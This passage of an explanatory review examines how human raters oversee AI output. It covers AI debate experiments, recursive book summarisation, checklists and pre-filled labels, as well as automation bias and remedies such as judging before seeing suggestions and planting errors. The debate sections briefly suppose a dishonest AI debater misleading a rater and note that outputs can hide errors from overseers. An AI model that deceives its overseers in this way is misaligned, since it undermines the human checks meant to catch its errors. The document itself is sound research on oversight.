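The most recent experiment used a much stronger debater. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people on Prolific, each of whom judged one exchange. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). The debaters knew more than the raters but had no privileged text, which is closer to the situation that debate is supposed to address. The team balanced each group between people whose initial general belief about the topic was correct and people whose belief was false.

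Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant change, while consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below chance, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if debate had only confused people into guessing at random. The consultancy group started near 50%, so random guessing would not have raised its accuracy. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the difference between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. The result is encouraging evidence that debate can correct false beliefs without a hidden text, but the evidence that it beats consultancy here is weaker than the headline result suggests.

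Combining raters' judgments helped more than having raters discuss the debate. Carro and colleagues pooled individual judgments into group votes, which were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident raters, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. When groups of people discussed the debate they had read, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). Raters' confidence was also a partial guide to accuracy. Ratings made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the ratings.

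Weaker AI models acting as judges gave mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant. Findings from AI judges, such as Khan and colleagues' comparison of quotations and arguments, may therefore not carry over to people.

### What a debate costs, and what the rater can still miss

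Debates are slow to judge. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, and participants in the *Confirmation bias* study spent about seven minutes on a question. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments in over a thousand hours of annotator time, an average of at least nine minutes each. Unaided raters in the Gemini study checked a sentence in about two and a half minutes. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a developer could often buy several independent ratings for the price of one debate.

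Michael and colleagues read the human debates that ended in a wrong judgment and tagged the causes, often more than one per debate. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38% the rater had overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the rater had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. The software could prevent that last mistake by requiring a second round. Better debaters would presumably make better use of the evidence, although a better dishonest debater would also be harder to refute.

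In these experiments, the rater always chose between two answers, one of which was supposed to be right, so the error counts also exclude cases where both are wrong. In real rating work, both responses may contain the same mistake, and two debaters rewarded for defending different responses have no reason to mention it. Even a thorough debate can therefore give the rater good reasons to prefer one response without revealing that both are wrong.

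### Splitting a book into parts

Some outputs are too long to cover in a debate of a few hundred words. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied task splitting to one such case, the summary of an entire novel. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each step. Raters judging a step near the top could use the summaries from the level below instead of the original text, so nobody had to read the whole book.

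Wu and colleagues report that their raters could supervise the model quickly this way. The final summaries were sensible but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

Suppose a model summarises a 100,000-word novel by dividing it into 50 sections of 2,000 words and writing 200 words on each. A rater who checks the final summary against these section summaries must read 10,000 words of them, a tenth of the novel's length. But checking all 50 section summaries would still mean reading the whole novel, so the total work falls only if raters check a sample. Checking a sample is reasonable for training, where the model can learn from it how to summarise other sections, but riskier for certifying one particular summary.

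The shortcut also changes what the rater is judging. Suppose a letter in chapter 3 looks unimportant and the section summary leaves it out, but in chapter 30 the letter turns out to be forged. The rater of chapter 3 had no reason to object, since the letter did not yet matter, and the rater of the final summary never sees the letter. Both can rate fairly even though the book summary leaves out an important part of the plot. If a section summary includes an invented event, the rater of the final summary will treat it as part of the source and may mark down a summary that correctly leaves it out.

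Small losses also add up between levels. If each level preserves a necessary detail 90% of the time, and there are three levels, the detail reaches the final summary only

$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

of the time. A rater can catch such losses by going back to the original text, but must first suspect that something is missing. One safeguard would be to have a few people read the whole book and rate the final summary directly, which would show how often good ratings of the parts go with a bad result.

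### Turning an instruction into a checklist

A checklist splits the criteria for a good answer instead of the text. Suppose a user asks for a polite email to a landlord, under 150 words, that reports a broken boiler and asks for a repair date. A model reads the request and writes four questions: is the email under 150 words, does it report the broken boiler, does it ask for a date, and is it polite? The rater answers yes or no to each one. The simplest score is the share of yes answers, or, if some questions matter more than others,

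$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $w_i$ is the weight of question $i$. With equal weights, an email that runs to 160 words and one that forgets to mention the boiler both score 75%, although only the first is any use. If the boiler question has a weight of 5 and the others 1 each, the scores are 87.5% and 37.5%.

The answers show where two raters disagree. When they answer three questions alike and differ only on politeness, the developer knows which instruction to clarify. The developer would learn little from overall scores of 5 and 3 out of 7 for the same email. Higher agreement does not prove that the ratings are better, however. An email that threatens the landlord with an invented law could get four yes answers from every rater, because none of the questions covers whether its claims are true.

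Whether model-written questions improve ratings seems to depend on the questions. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) tested checklists of such questions with AI raters and found that they did not always help. Even the items the study classed as negative often overlapped with items people had written, so an item can resemble a sensible human question without being useful. A human rater might notice and ignore a bad item when an AI rater would not, but has little opportunity to do so if the form requires an answer to every question.

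Checklists also take time. Twelve questions at 15 seconds each add three minutes per response, and accuracy questions take much longer because the rater has to look things up. Splitting "is this answer true?" into five smaller factual questions helps only if the rater can answer them. A free-text box for problems the questions do not cover would let a careful rater report the invented law, but it would take a little more time, and somebody would have to read the comment.

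## Does filling in labels beforehand save time, and what does it do to the labels?

With pre-filled labels, a model fills in the form first and the rater accepts or corrects its answers, whereas a checklist leaves every answer to the rater. If a form asks what kind of message a customer has sent and "complaint" is already ticked, a rater who agrees can move on, so accepting the label takes less effort than any other response.

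Raters given prefilled labels can leave a wrong label in place (undercorrection) or change a right one (overcorrection). Beck and colleagues found that people with a low opinion of AI leave fewer wrong labels in place but also change more right ones. A developer who sees many corrections therefore can't tell from the number alone whether the model is poor or the raters distrust AI.

### Correcting grammatical labels

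Linguists have corrected machine-made labels for decades. For the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text from the early 1990s, a program first labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, with 7–9% of words wrong, and people then corrected the labels. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, recount that labelling this text from scratch took twice as long as correcting the program's labels and led to about 50% more errors.

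Fort and Sagot studied how accurate such a program has to be. They trained eight versions, on anything from ten sentences to about 38,000, and two people corrected the output. One needed about 7.5 minutes to label ten sentences from scratch and the other 11.5, but both needed only 2.5 minutes to correct the output of the best version, which was 96.4% accurate. Both people labeled from scratch after they had done the corrections, when they had more practice, so practice does not explain the time saved.

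Only the worst version, at 66.5% accuracy, slowed annotators significantly compared with the best. In ten sentences, or about 207 words, the best version left roughly 7 errors to fix, an 81.6% accurate one left 38, and the worst left 69. Fort and Sagot suggest that reading takes the same time whatever the quality, and that corrections only add noticeable time once there are many of them. But each person corrected just 20 sentences from each version, which is too few to rule out moderate differences.

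The effect on accuracy differed between the two people. The less accurate one improved from 94.1% to 97.1% with the best version. The more accurate one fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with the version that was 81.6% accurate, despite having already labelled the same sentences from scratch. That is about 12 extra mistakes in 523 words, and they were so obvious that Fort and Sagot blamed a lapse in concentration. With the best version, this person made fewer random slips but repeated the program's recurring error of labelling past participles as adjectives.

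### Marking translation errors in advance

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used pre-filling to judge the output of translation systems. Twenty-one professional translators checked translations from English into German. They highlighted each error, marked it as minor or major, and then scored the translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool based on GPT-4 had already highlighted possible errors. It tended to mark too much, on the theory that people can delete a false mark faster than they can find a missing one. The raters still chose the final score.

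The paper's headline result is that the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31. But the time per segment, a piece of text averaging 18 words, fell only from 58 seconds to 52, or about 10%. The time per error fell so much further because assisted segments ended up with 1.63 marked errors on average, compared with 0.45 for unassisted ones, and the tool had supplied 1.51 marks per segment to begin with. Raters who accepted every mark without reading it would have had an even better time per error. (The 71 seconds must also come from a different kind of average, since 58 divided by 0.45 is about 129.)

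To test whether raters were paying attention, the team inserted nonsense, such as "the meeting squirrels are never", into some translations and made sure the tool had not marked it. Assisted raters marked the nonsense 71% of the time and unassisted raters 56%. However, assisted raters scored the damaged translation lower than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unassisted raters. Seeing the tool miss the nonsense also made people a little more careful. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before such a test and 73% in the one just after.

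Skipping segments could save more. The tool found no errors in 23.8% of segments, and raters added none in nearly nine out of ten of these. When Zouhar and colleagues automatically gave a perfect score to every segment in which the tool found no errors, only one pair of translation systems changed places in the ranking. They estimate that this would save almost a quarter of the budget, though error-free segments are presumably quicker to rate, so it would save a smaller share of working hours. Raters may also search less carefully when the tool has marked nothing, which would make the tool look more reliable than it is.

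Other studies suggest that such tools miss many errors. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators error marks from the same GPT-4 tool or from one based on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Working from scratch, these translators had found 2.7 times as many errors as the tools. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that two automatic tools covered only 36–49% of the errors that one group of human raters marked. Skipping segments can still rank the systems correctly if the missed errors are spread evenly among them, but it is a poor way to certify that a particular translation is correct.

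In an experiment by Riley and colleagues, pre-filled error marks saved translators 12% of their time on Chinese-to-English translations and 2% on English-to-German ones. The translators deleted or changed about half of the marks and added roughly two new ones for each mark the tool had supplied, so they still had to do most of the searching. Their final marks agreed better with a separate set that people had made and reviewed without AI, which suggests that quality improved. The team also planted false marks on correct words. Translators left 12.8% of these unchanged in one language pair and 24.8% in the other, but one person left 78.8%.

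Newer models have not made the marks reliable. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four models with human raters, although none of the four was among the strongest available. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Agreement between two human raters had an F1 of only 0.51, even when any overlap between their marks counted as a match, and agreement between the best model and the human raters had an F1 of 0.44. For minor errors, F1 was 0.33 between the two human raters and 0.17 between the model and the human raters.

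More accurate marks might not save much time. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied professional translators who corrected translations instead of rating them. Some saw highlights wherever at least two of three other translators had made a change, but even these highlights did not make them consistently faster. Among translators who worked with any kind of highlight, two-thirds were slower on biomedical texts than they had been without highlights, taking up to twice as long, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts, working up to three times as fast. The researchers suspect that translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can fix a clumsy phrase quickly. Highlights did lead translators to correct more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted.

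### When the label is an interpretation

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people on Prolific to label excerpts from recorded community conversations in New York and Boston. In the New York conversations, people talked about COVID-19 and vaccines, and raters chose from 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts per city. Some worked without suggestions, some saw a list of suggested themes below the excerpt, with or without a note that AI had produced it, and some saw the suggestions already highlighted in the form. The suggestions came from GPT-4, except in one condition that used Llama 3.1 70B.

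Raters working alone on the New York set took 54 seconds per quotation, those with highlighted labels took 66, and those with a list from GPT-4 took about 78. But the assisted raters also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. If that took 12 seconds, it would explain the whole delay for the highlighted labels. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that suggestions save time, but it doesn't show that they slow raters down.

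*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports that filling in labels beforehand did save time on another subjective task, labelling the emotions that a text might evoke. Two people first checked a language model's labels on 40 short texts and later worked without them, which took about 50% longer. This is weak evidence because there were only two raters, but practice should have made the later round faster.

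Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, tested trained annotators on a harder task. The annotators labelled words in Brazilian television news with "frames", the background scenes that words bring to mind. "Buy" and "sell", for example, present the same transaction from different points of view. LOME, a program built on a language model, filled in labels beforehand. The average time per sentence fell from 15.0 minutes to 13.0 with pre-filling, but the pre-filled round came second, so practice may have helped. Pre-filling saved no time in seven of the twelve documents. The five annotators, who were also co-authors, accepted only 6.6% of LOME's proposals unchanged.

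| Task | Raters | Assistant | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classes | Two people with some knowledge of linguistics | Tagger, 96.4% accurate | −67% and −78% |
| Emotions | Two annotators | Language model | about −33% |
| Frames | Five trained annotators | LOME | −13% |
| Translation errors, English–German | Professional translators | GPT-4 tool | −10% |
| Translation errors, two language pairs | Professional translators | GPT-4 or Gemini 1.0 Pro tool | −12% and −2% |
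| Themes in conversations | Prolific raters | GPT-4, highlighted labels | +22%, including an extra question |

### Why the saving depends on the task

Suppose it takes a rater $m$ seconds to label an item from scratch, $r$ seconds to check a proposed label, and $c$ more seconds to correct it. If a share $e$ of the proposals is wrong, pre-filling saves time when

$$r + e\,c < m$$

Word classes meet this condition easily. An annotator can see instantly that "table" is a noun, but needs longer to choose and type one of 36 codes. The faster of Fort and Sagot's two annotators spent about 2.2 seconds per word when labelling from scratch, and 0.7 seconds when checking and correcting the best tagger's labels.

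When a label requires interpretation, $r$ is almost as large as $m$. To judge whether a speaker's story shows mistrust of the vaccine, the rater has to read the story and think about what the speaker meant, even if a label is already there. Suppose this takes 54 seconds from scratch and 50 seconds with a proposal. If 60% of proposals need a correction that takes 10 seconds, the average with pre-filling is 56 seconds, 2 seconds slower than labeling from scratch. Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques left rating time almost unchanged, possibly also because raters still had to read the text.

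The formula assumes that raters check every proposal. A rater who stops checking saves time on any task, so if labels are hard to check and raters still get much faster, a developer should suspect that they have stopped checking.

### How suggestions change the labels

The suggestions did not make Schroeder and colleagues' raters faster, but they had a large effect on the labels. Without assistance, a majority of the five raters chose 40% of the New York labels that GPT-4 proposed. When raters had seen the proposals, a majority chose 81–87% of them, depending on the display. Assisted raters also said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers. However, 11.6% of raters overall failed the test questions with fairly clear answers, and this rate did not differ significantly between conditions.

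The changes would affect what a researcher learned from the conversations. Without help, raters found four quotations in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, which made this the rarest of three personal motives. With GPT-4's list on the screen, they found 19, and this motive tied for second place.

Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels as an answer key for GPT-4. Its labels were the same both times, but its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. In both cases the answer key came from a majority vote of five people who had each reviewed the labels, so neither human review nor voting prevented the inflation.

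The higher scores might be partly justified if the suggestions pointed raters to themes they would have missed. Scoring GPT-4 against the labels of raters who saw only Llama's suggestions could test this. If those raters mostly copied Llama, GPT-4's score should rise only towards 0.62, the F1 between the two models' own labels. A clearly higher score would suggest that the raters used the suggestions to find themes for themselves.

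### Losing the differences between raters

When a label has one right answer, differences between raters are errors. But for subjective labels, such as whether a comment is hateful, the developer may want to record those differences. If three out of five people find a comment hateful but all five accept a pre-filled "yes", the labels won't show the disagreement.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a share $q$ of raters would choose a label on their own, and a share $f$ of all raters accept the suggestion whatever they think. The share who end up choosing the label is

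$$f + (1-f)\,q$$

If 40% of raters would choose a label unaided, and half of all raters accept it when it is suggested while the rest decide for themselves, 70% end up choosing it and a minority view becomes the majority label. Differences between groups also shrink. If 60% of one group and 20% of another would choose the label unaided, the same acceptance rate raises the shares to 80% and 60%, so the gap falls from 40 points to 20. A model trained on these labels would underestimate how differently the two groups see the comment.

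Belcavello and colleagues present their results as a counterexample, because the average number of different frames per document rose from 68 to 81 with pre-filling. But the annotators also labelled 24% more words, which alone would bring in more frames. The assisted labels were also closer to LOME's output than the unassisted labels were. The experiment shows that trained people can rewrite most of what a program proposes, but it did not measure whether different people still disagreed about the same sentence.

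Some of the variation that pre-filling removes is error, because people skip words, misread instructions and get tired. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may be noisier than the models on such tasks. Zouhar and colleagues asked roughly 30% of their raters to repeat their work two months later. Without assistance, the correlation between a person's first and second scores was only 0.22, which is hard to explain if each person had a stable view of each translation. With assistance it was 0.49, although seeing the same pre-filled marks again would make people more consistent even if the marks were wrong.

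Raters can also catch careless mistakes without a model's suggestions. Riley and colleagues had translators review their own earlier marks, and the translators added marks for 30% more errors in one language pair and 41% more in the other. After the review, their marks agreed slightly better with those of people who had worked independently, so at least some of the additions were probably real errors. For subjective labels, a second look would let raters fix slips while keeping their own interpretation, but the developer would have to pay for each item twice.

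## Why do raters accept wrong assistance, and what reduces it?

Raters often adopt an assistant's suggestions, including wrong ones, that they would not have chosen alone. Researchers explain this in several ways, and each explanation implies a different remedy.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that this happens because thinking through every suggestion takes effort, so people form a general opinion of how competent the system is and rely on that instead. They may then treat an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. If this is right, a remedy has to interrupt this habit or change the rater's opinion of the assistant.

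Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees, which can affect even someone trying to judge independently. For example, the linguists who corrected a parser's output drifted towards its analysis. If anchoring is why raters accept wrong suggestions, having raters form their own judgment before they see the suggestion should help. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people made better decisions in that order.

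Raters may also accept a suggestion because checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. In that case, they should accept fewer errors when checking becomes easier or right answers are better rewarded. The explanations overlap and are hard to separate. For example, Beck and colleagues cite a finding by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) that anchoring grows stronger when people have little time. A desire to save effort would produce the same result, since each check takes up a larger share of the time available.

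### When is a check worth the effort?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the effort explanation in five studies with 731 people on Prolific. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, whether or not they could have solved the maze alone.

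Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Drawing the path made no clear difference on either size, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone. A path written out in words ("left, up, right, up...") did not help, even though it contained the same information. Participants had to trace it on the maze themselves, so it saved them little work.

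Payment mattered too. In a study with 114 people, each correct answer paid 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. A simple model shows why. Let $e$ be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check reveals the error, $B$ the reward for a right answer and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking pays when

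$$e\,d\,B > c$$

If one suggestion in five is wrong and a check always reveals the error, each check is worth 10 cents on average at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants earn 10 cents in 30 seconds and 0.2 cents in less than one second.

The mazes were unusually well suited to checking because the explanation always contained visible proof of the error, whereas a wrong fact-check can be coherent and contain no such proof. In an exploratory version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw this version, and a program that can mark the faulty part of a path has already detected the error, so it could withhold the suggestion instead.

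### Checking emission figures

Beck and colleagues tested several of these ideas on a realistic labelling task. Their 2,784 participants, recruited on Prolific, checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. In a typical task, participants read that, according to the AI, a company's "Scope 3" emissions (indirect emissions along its value chain) were 533 in 2020, and judged whether this was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and based the wrong ones on errors that language models had made with such tables. Experts had established the correct values.

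Everyone judged ten tables. The researchers varied three conditions independently, which produced eight groups:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants who rejected a suggestion either had to type in the correct value or did not.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables, with four wrong suggestions and three right ones, counted towards the results. The researchers also had 1,230 of the participants' answers to a survey about AI and automation, taken at least a week earlier.

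Seeing three early errors made no meaningful difference to later judgments, which is evidence against the idea that raters quickly form a lasting opinion of an assistant. By contrast, in an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021), which Beck and colleagues cite, people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck and colleagues suggest that their own participants may already have had firm opinions, or may have judged each table afresh. Some may also have missed the early errors and so had no reason to think less of the assistant.

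The bonus had no consistent effect either, unlike the payments in the maze study, but it was a much weaker incentive. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, about 4% of the £1.95 fee, and could only guess what score would be enough. The maze participants knew they would get 50 cents for every right answer. However, raters in the Gemini fact-checking study still followed wrong verdicts when they had the chance to double their hourly pay, so a larger bonus would not necessarily have helped.

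Money also cannot help raters who lack the necessary knowledge. Participants caught 82% of the suggestions with a misspelled number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's definitions, even though the definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. One table's suggestion was correct, but recognising this required specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Beck and colleagues think that many participants were already trying hard, which would also explain why the bonus had no effect.

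Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics. People with less favourable views changed more suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI. If that is typical, ordinary online raters in the United States tend to trust AI.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows how often people accepted errors but not how many of those errors they would have made on their own.

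### Why more missed errors went with higher accuracy

The paper's abstract states that required corrections made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Yet in the results, participants who had to type in corrections were right 68% of the time, and those who did not were right 66% of the time. Both findings hold, because accuracy depends on two kinds of mistake. If $U$ is the share of wrong suggestions that raters accept and $O$ the share of right suggestions that they reject, accuracy on the seven tables is

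$$\tfrac{4}{7}(1-U) + \tfrac{3}{7}(1-O)$$

If the typing requirement raised $U$ by two points, that alone would lower accuracy by 1.1 points. For accuracy to be two points higher, $O$ must have fallen by about seven points. People who had to type in a value rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, and accuracy gained more from the extra right ones they kept than it lost from the extra wrong ones they accepted. They may have wanted to avoid the extra work. Some may also have looked for the correct value and found that the suggestion was right.

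The two-point gain is small and did not persist in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent. The requirement therefore changed which mistakes people made but had no clear effect on how many. This can still matter for training data, because a majority vote does not remove errors that several raters accepted from the same assistant, while unnecessary rejections probably vary more from rater to rater.

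Beck and colleagues recommend that one group of raters judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects. Raters would then not create extra work for themselves by rejecting a suggestion. This split would probably also bring back some unnecessary rejections, but the second group could catch them when looking up the correct values.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

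Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to make people think before they follow an AI. One had participants answer alone and then let them change their answer after seeing the suggestion. Another showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and the last made them wait 30 seconds for it. The experiment had 199 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The results for the ingredient were:

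| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that slow people down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The slower designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points, but people using them still did much worse on meals with wrong suggestions than people without AI. Acceptance of wrong suggestions for the complete decision, including the replacement, fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

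Overall accuracy barely changed, so the slower designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the table implies that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. A gain of 19 points on wrong suggestions and a loss of five on right ones cancel out when the AI is right about 79% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same effects would lower overall accuracy by 2.6 points. This rough estimate suggests that slowing raters down makes most sense with a mediocre assistant, or on items where a good one has low confidence. Buçinca and colleagues propose saving the strictest designs for the few cases where they would help most.

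These results pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works by itself. Everyone in the hotel-review experiment judged before seeing the advice, so that experiment could not show what difference judging first made.

Participants rated the slower designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system again were slightly lower, but not significantly. Trust and liking fell most clearly among people who said they enjoy demanding mental work, although these people benefited most from the slower designs. Their acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the other participants it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted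 writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

Judging first also takes longer than labeling without suggestions, because the rater labels the item from scratch and then compares the result with the suggestion. The labels may be better, but the usual reason for suggesting labels is to save time.

### Revealing the model's labels afterwards

Reviewing the model's output only where it differs from the rater's label can limit the extra time. If labeling an item takes 20 seconds, a review takes 30, and the labels differ on 15% of items, the average is 24.5 seconds per item, compared with 50 if someone reviewed every item.

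The language-learning company Duolingo uses a process of this kind. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo's annotators labelled what short texts in eleven languages imply about the speaker, such as being an adult or a vegetarian. The annotators made their judgments before anyone considered the models' outputs, to avoid anchoring. A senior expert then reviewed random samples and selected cases where the annotator and model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

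Such a review can find labels that annotators missed. When Gao and colleagues compared older, routine labels with the revised ones, the attributes that annotators had marked were nearly always right, but for most attributes the annotators had missed many cases, often around half. The model had flagged some of these, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that needed the vegetarian label. The team had chosen the texts largely because the model's labels differed from the annotators', so annotators probably miss fewer cases in ordinary material.

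No comparison group saw the model's labels from the start, so the project doesn't show how much anchoring the precaution prevented. GPT-4o may also have influenced how annotators understood the categories before they labelled anything, because it had helped identify the patterns behind the detailed guidelines. Experts did review and rewrite those patterns. Reviewing only disagreements misses any mistake that the annotator and the model share.

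Gao and colleagues report that work that once took about two weeks now takes about three hours. The work is faster because a language model labels the texts in production, not because annotators are later shown its output.

### Making the check easier

The maze results suggest that designers should ask how quickly a rater could spot a wrong suggestion on the screen. In the emissions task, for instance, an assistant could highlight the table cell it took its figure from, so that a rater would see at once if the figure came from the wrong year. The highlight would not help with a figure that broke one of the definitions, because the rater would still have to understand the definition. The selected quotations shown to the Gemini raters played a similar role in fact-checking.

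Easier checks need not make raters ignore good advice. On the largest mazes, drawing the path reduced over-reliance and raised overall accuracy, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned that comparison. They also found that people placed a higher monetary value on easy explanations than on difficult ones. Raters may therefore welcome easier checks, whereas they tolerate a 30-second wait at best.

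The developer is mainly responsible for finding a form of evidence that makes errors visible. Some outputs may have no such evidence. OpenAI's experienced engineers found even specific comments on code hard to check.

### Planting errors to see who notices

Developers can also plant errors in the assistant's advice to measure how often raters accept them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this with 12 university-educated people in Taiwan who had teaching experience. The participants first scored 12 teaching videos alone, from 1 to 5 on ten aspects such as factual accuracy and pace. They then saw scores and reasons from an AI rater based on Gemini 3 Flash, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own.

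The researchers had altered 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points. They told the experts to verify the assistant's scores rather than copy them, but did not tell them that some were false. After a fairness check, 26 planted errors remained. Experts clearly disagreed with the false scores 44% of the time, compared with 10% for scores close to the reference. They noticed 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They also caught overly generous scores more often (51%) than overly harsh ones (40%).

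The experts missed more than half of the planted errors, but few of their ratings got worse as a result. They changed only 21% of their ratings after seeing a false score, and only 17% of those changes, about 11 ratings out of 312, moved towards the false score and away from the reference. The experts already had their own scores, which stood unless they changed them. In a pre-filled form, by contrast, an error that the rater overlooks goes into the data. The choice of default answer may therefore matter as much as how alert the rater is.

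The same default limits the benefit of good advice. Experts changed only 17% of their ratings when the AI's score was close to the reference. When the AI's scores were unaltered, assistance reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the person who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. Measured against scores from the experts' unaided ratings, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. Some of the improvement might also come from seeing the videos a second time, since no group rated them twice without AI.

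Planted errors are hard to use as a routine check. Each one requires someone who knows the right answer, and the researchers had to discard eight of their 34. Measuring one rater also takes many planted errors. If a rater catches 44% of 26, the margin of error is about plus or minus 19 points. If one item in twenty contains a planted error, the rater must complete 520 items to get even that precision. The developer must also remove the false suggestions from the final data, and raters who discover the test may feel tricked.

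Planted errors can change raters' behaviour too. The translators who had just seen a tool miss obvious nonsense then accepted fewer of its marks, and some of the marks they rejected may have been right. A good catch rate on planted errors is also weak evidence that raters will catch errors they lack the knowledge to recognise. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. In one biology video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI rater caught the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

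### Telling raters where the advice comes from

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested labels such as "written by AI" with 505 people on Prolific, who rated the logic of comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Different groups saw the same comments with different labels, but people had actually written all of them with AI assistance.

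On a five-point scale, participants gave the fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when the label named a human author, 3.37 when it named a human author with AI assistance, 2.53 when it named an AI, and 2.40 when there was no label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. Both human labels therefore made people less critical of the fallacies, while the AI label did not make them more critical than no label. This suggests that a developer could do harm by presenting AI advice as a person's work, or as a person's work that an AI had only polished.

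Nahar and colleagues labelled the comments people were judging, not an assistant's advice, so the result may not carry over to rating tools. But the evidence from rating tools is also discouraging. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, raters adopted most of the suggested themes whether or not a note told them that AI had produced the list. Repeated warnings in the Gemini study did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts either. Labelling is honest and easy, and it did not lower the ratings of sound arguments in the news-comment experiment, but it seems too weak to prevent over-reliance.

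### Training raters or choosing sceptical ones

Training could teach raters about automation bias or about the subject they are judging. On training about bias, Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions during diagnosis improved accuracy more than courses on the pitfalls of decision-making. This evidence is indirect and comes from another profession, but it fits the weak effect of warnings.

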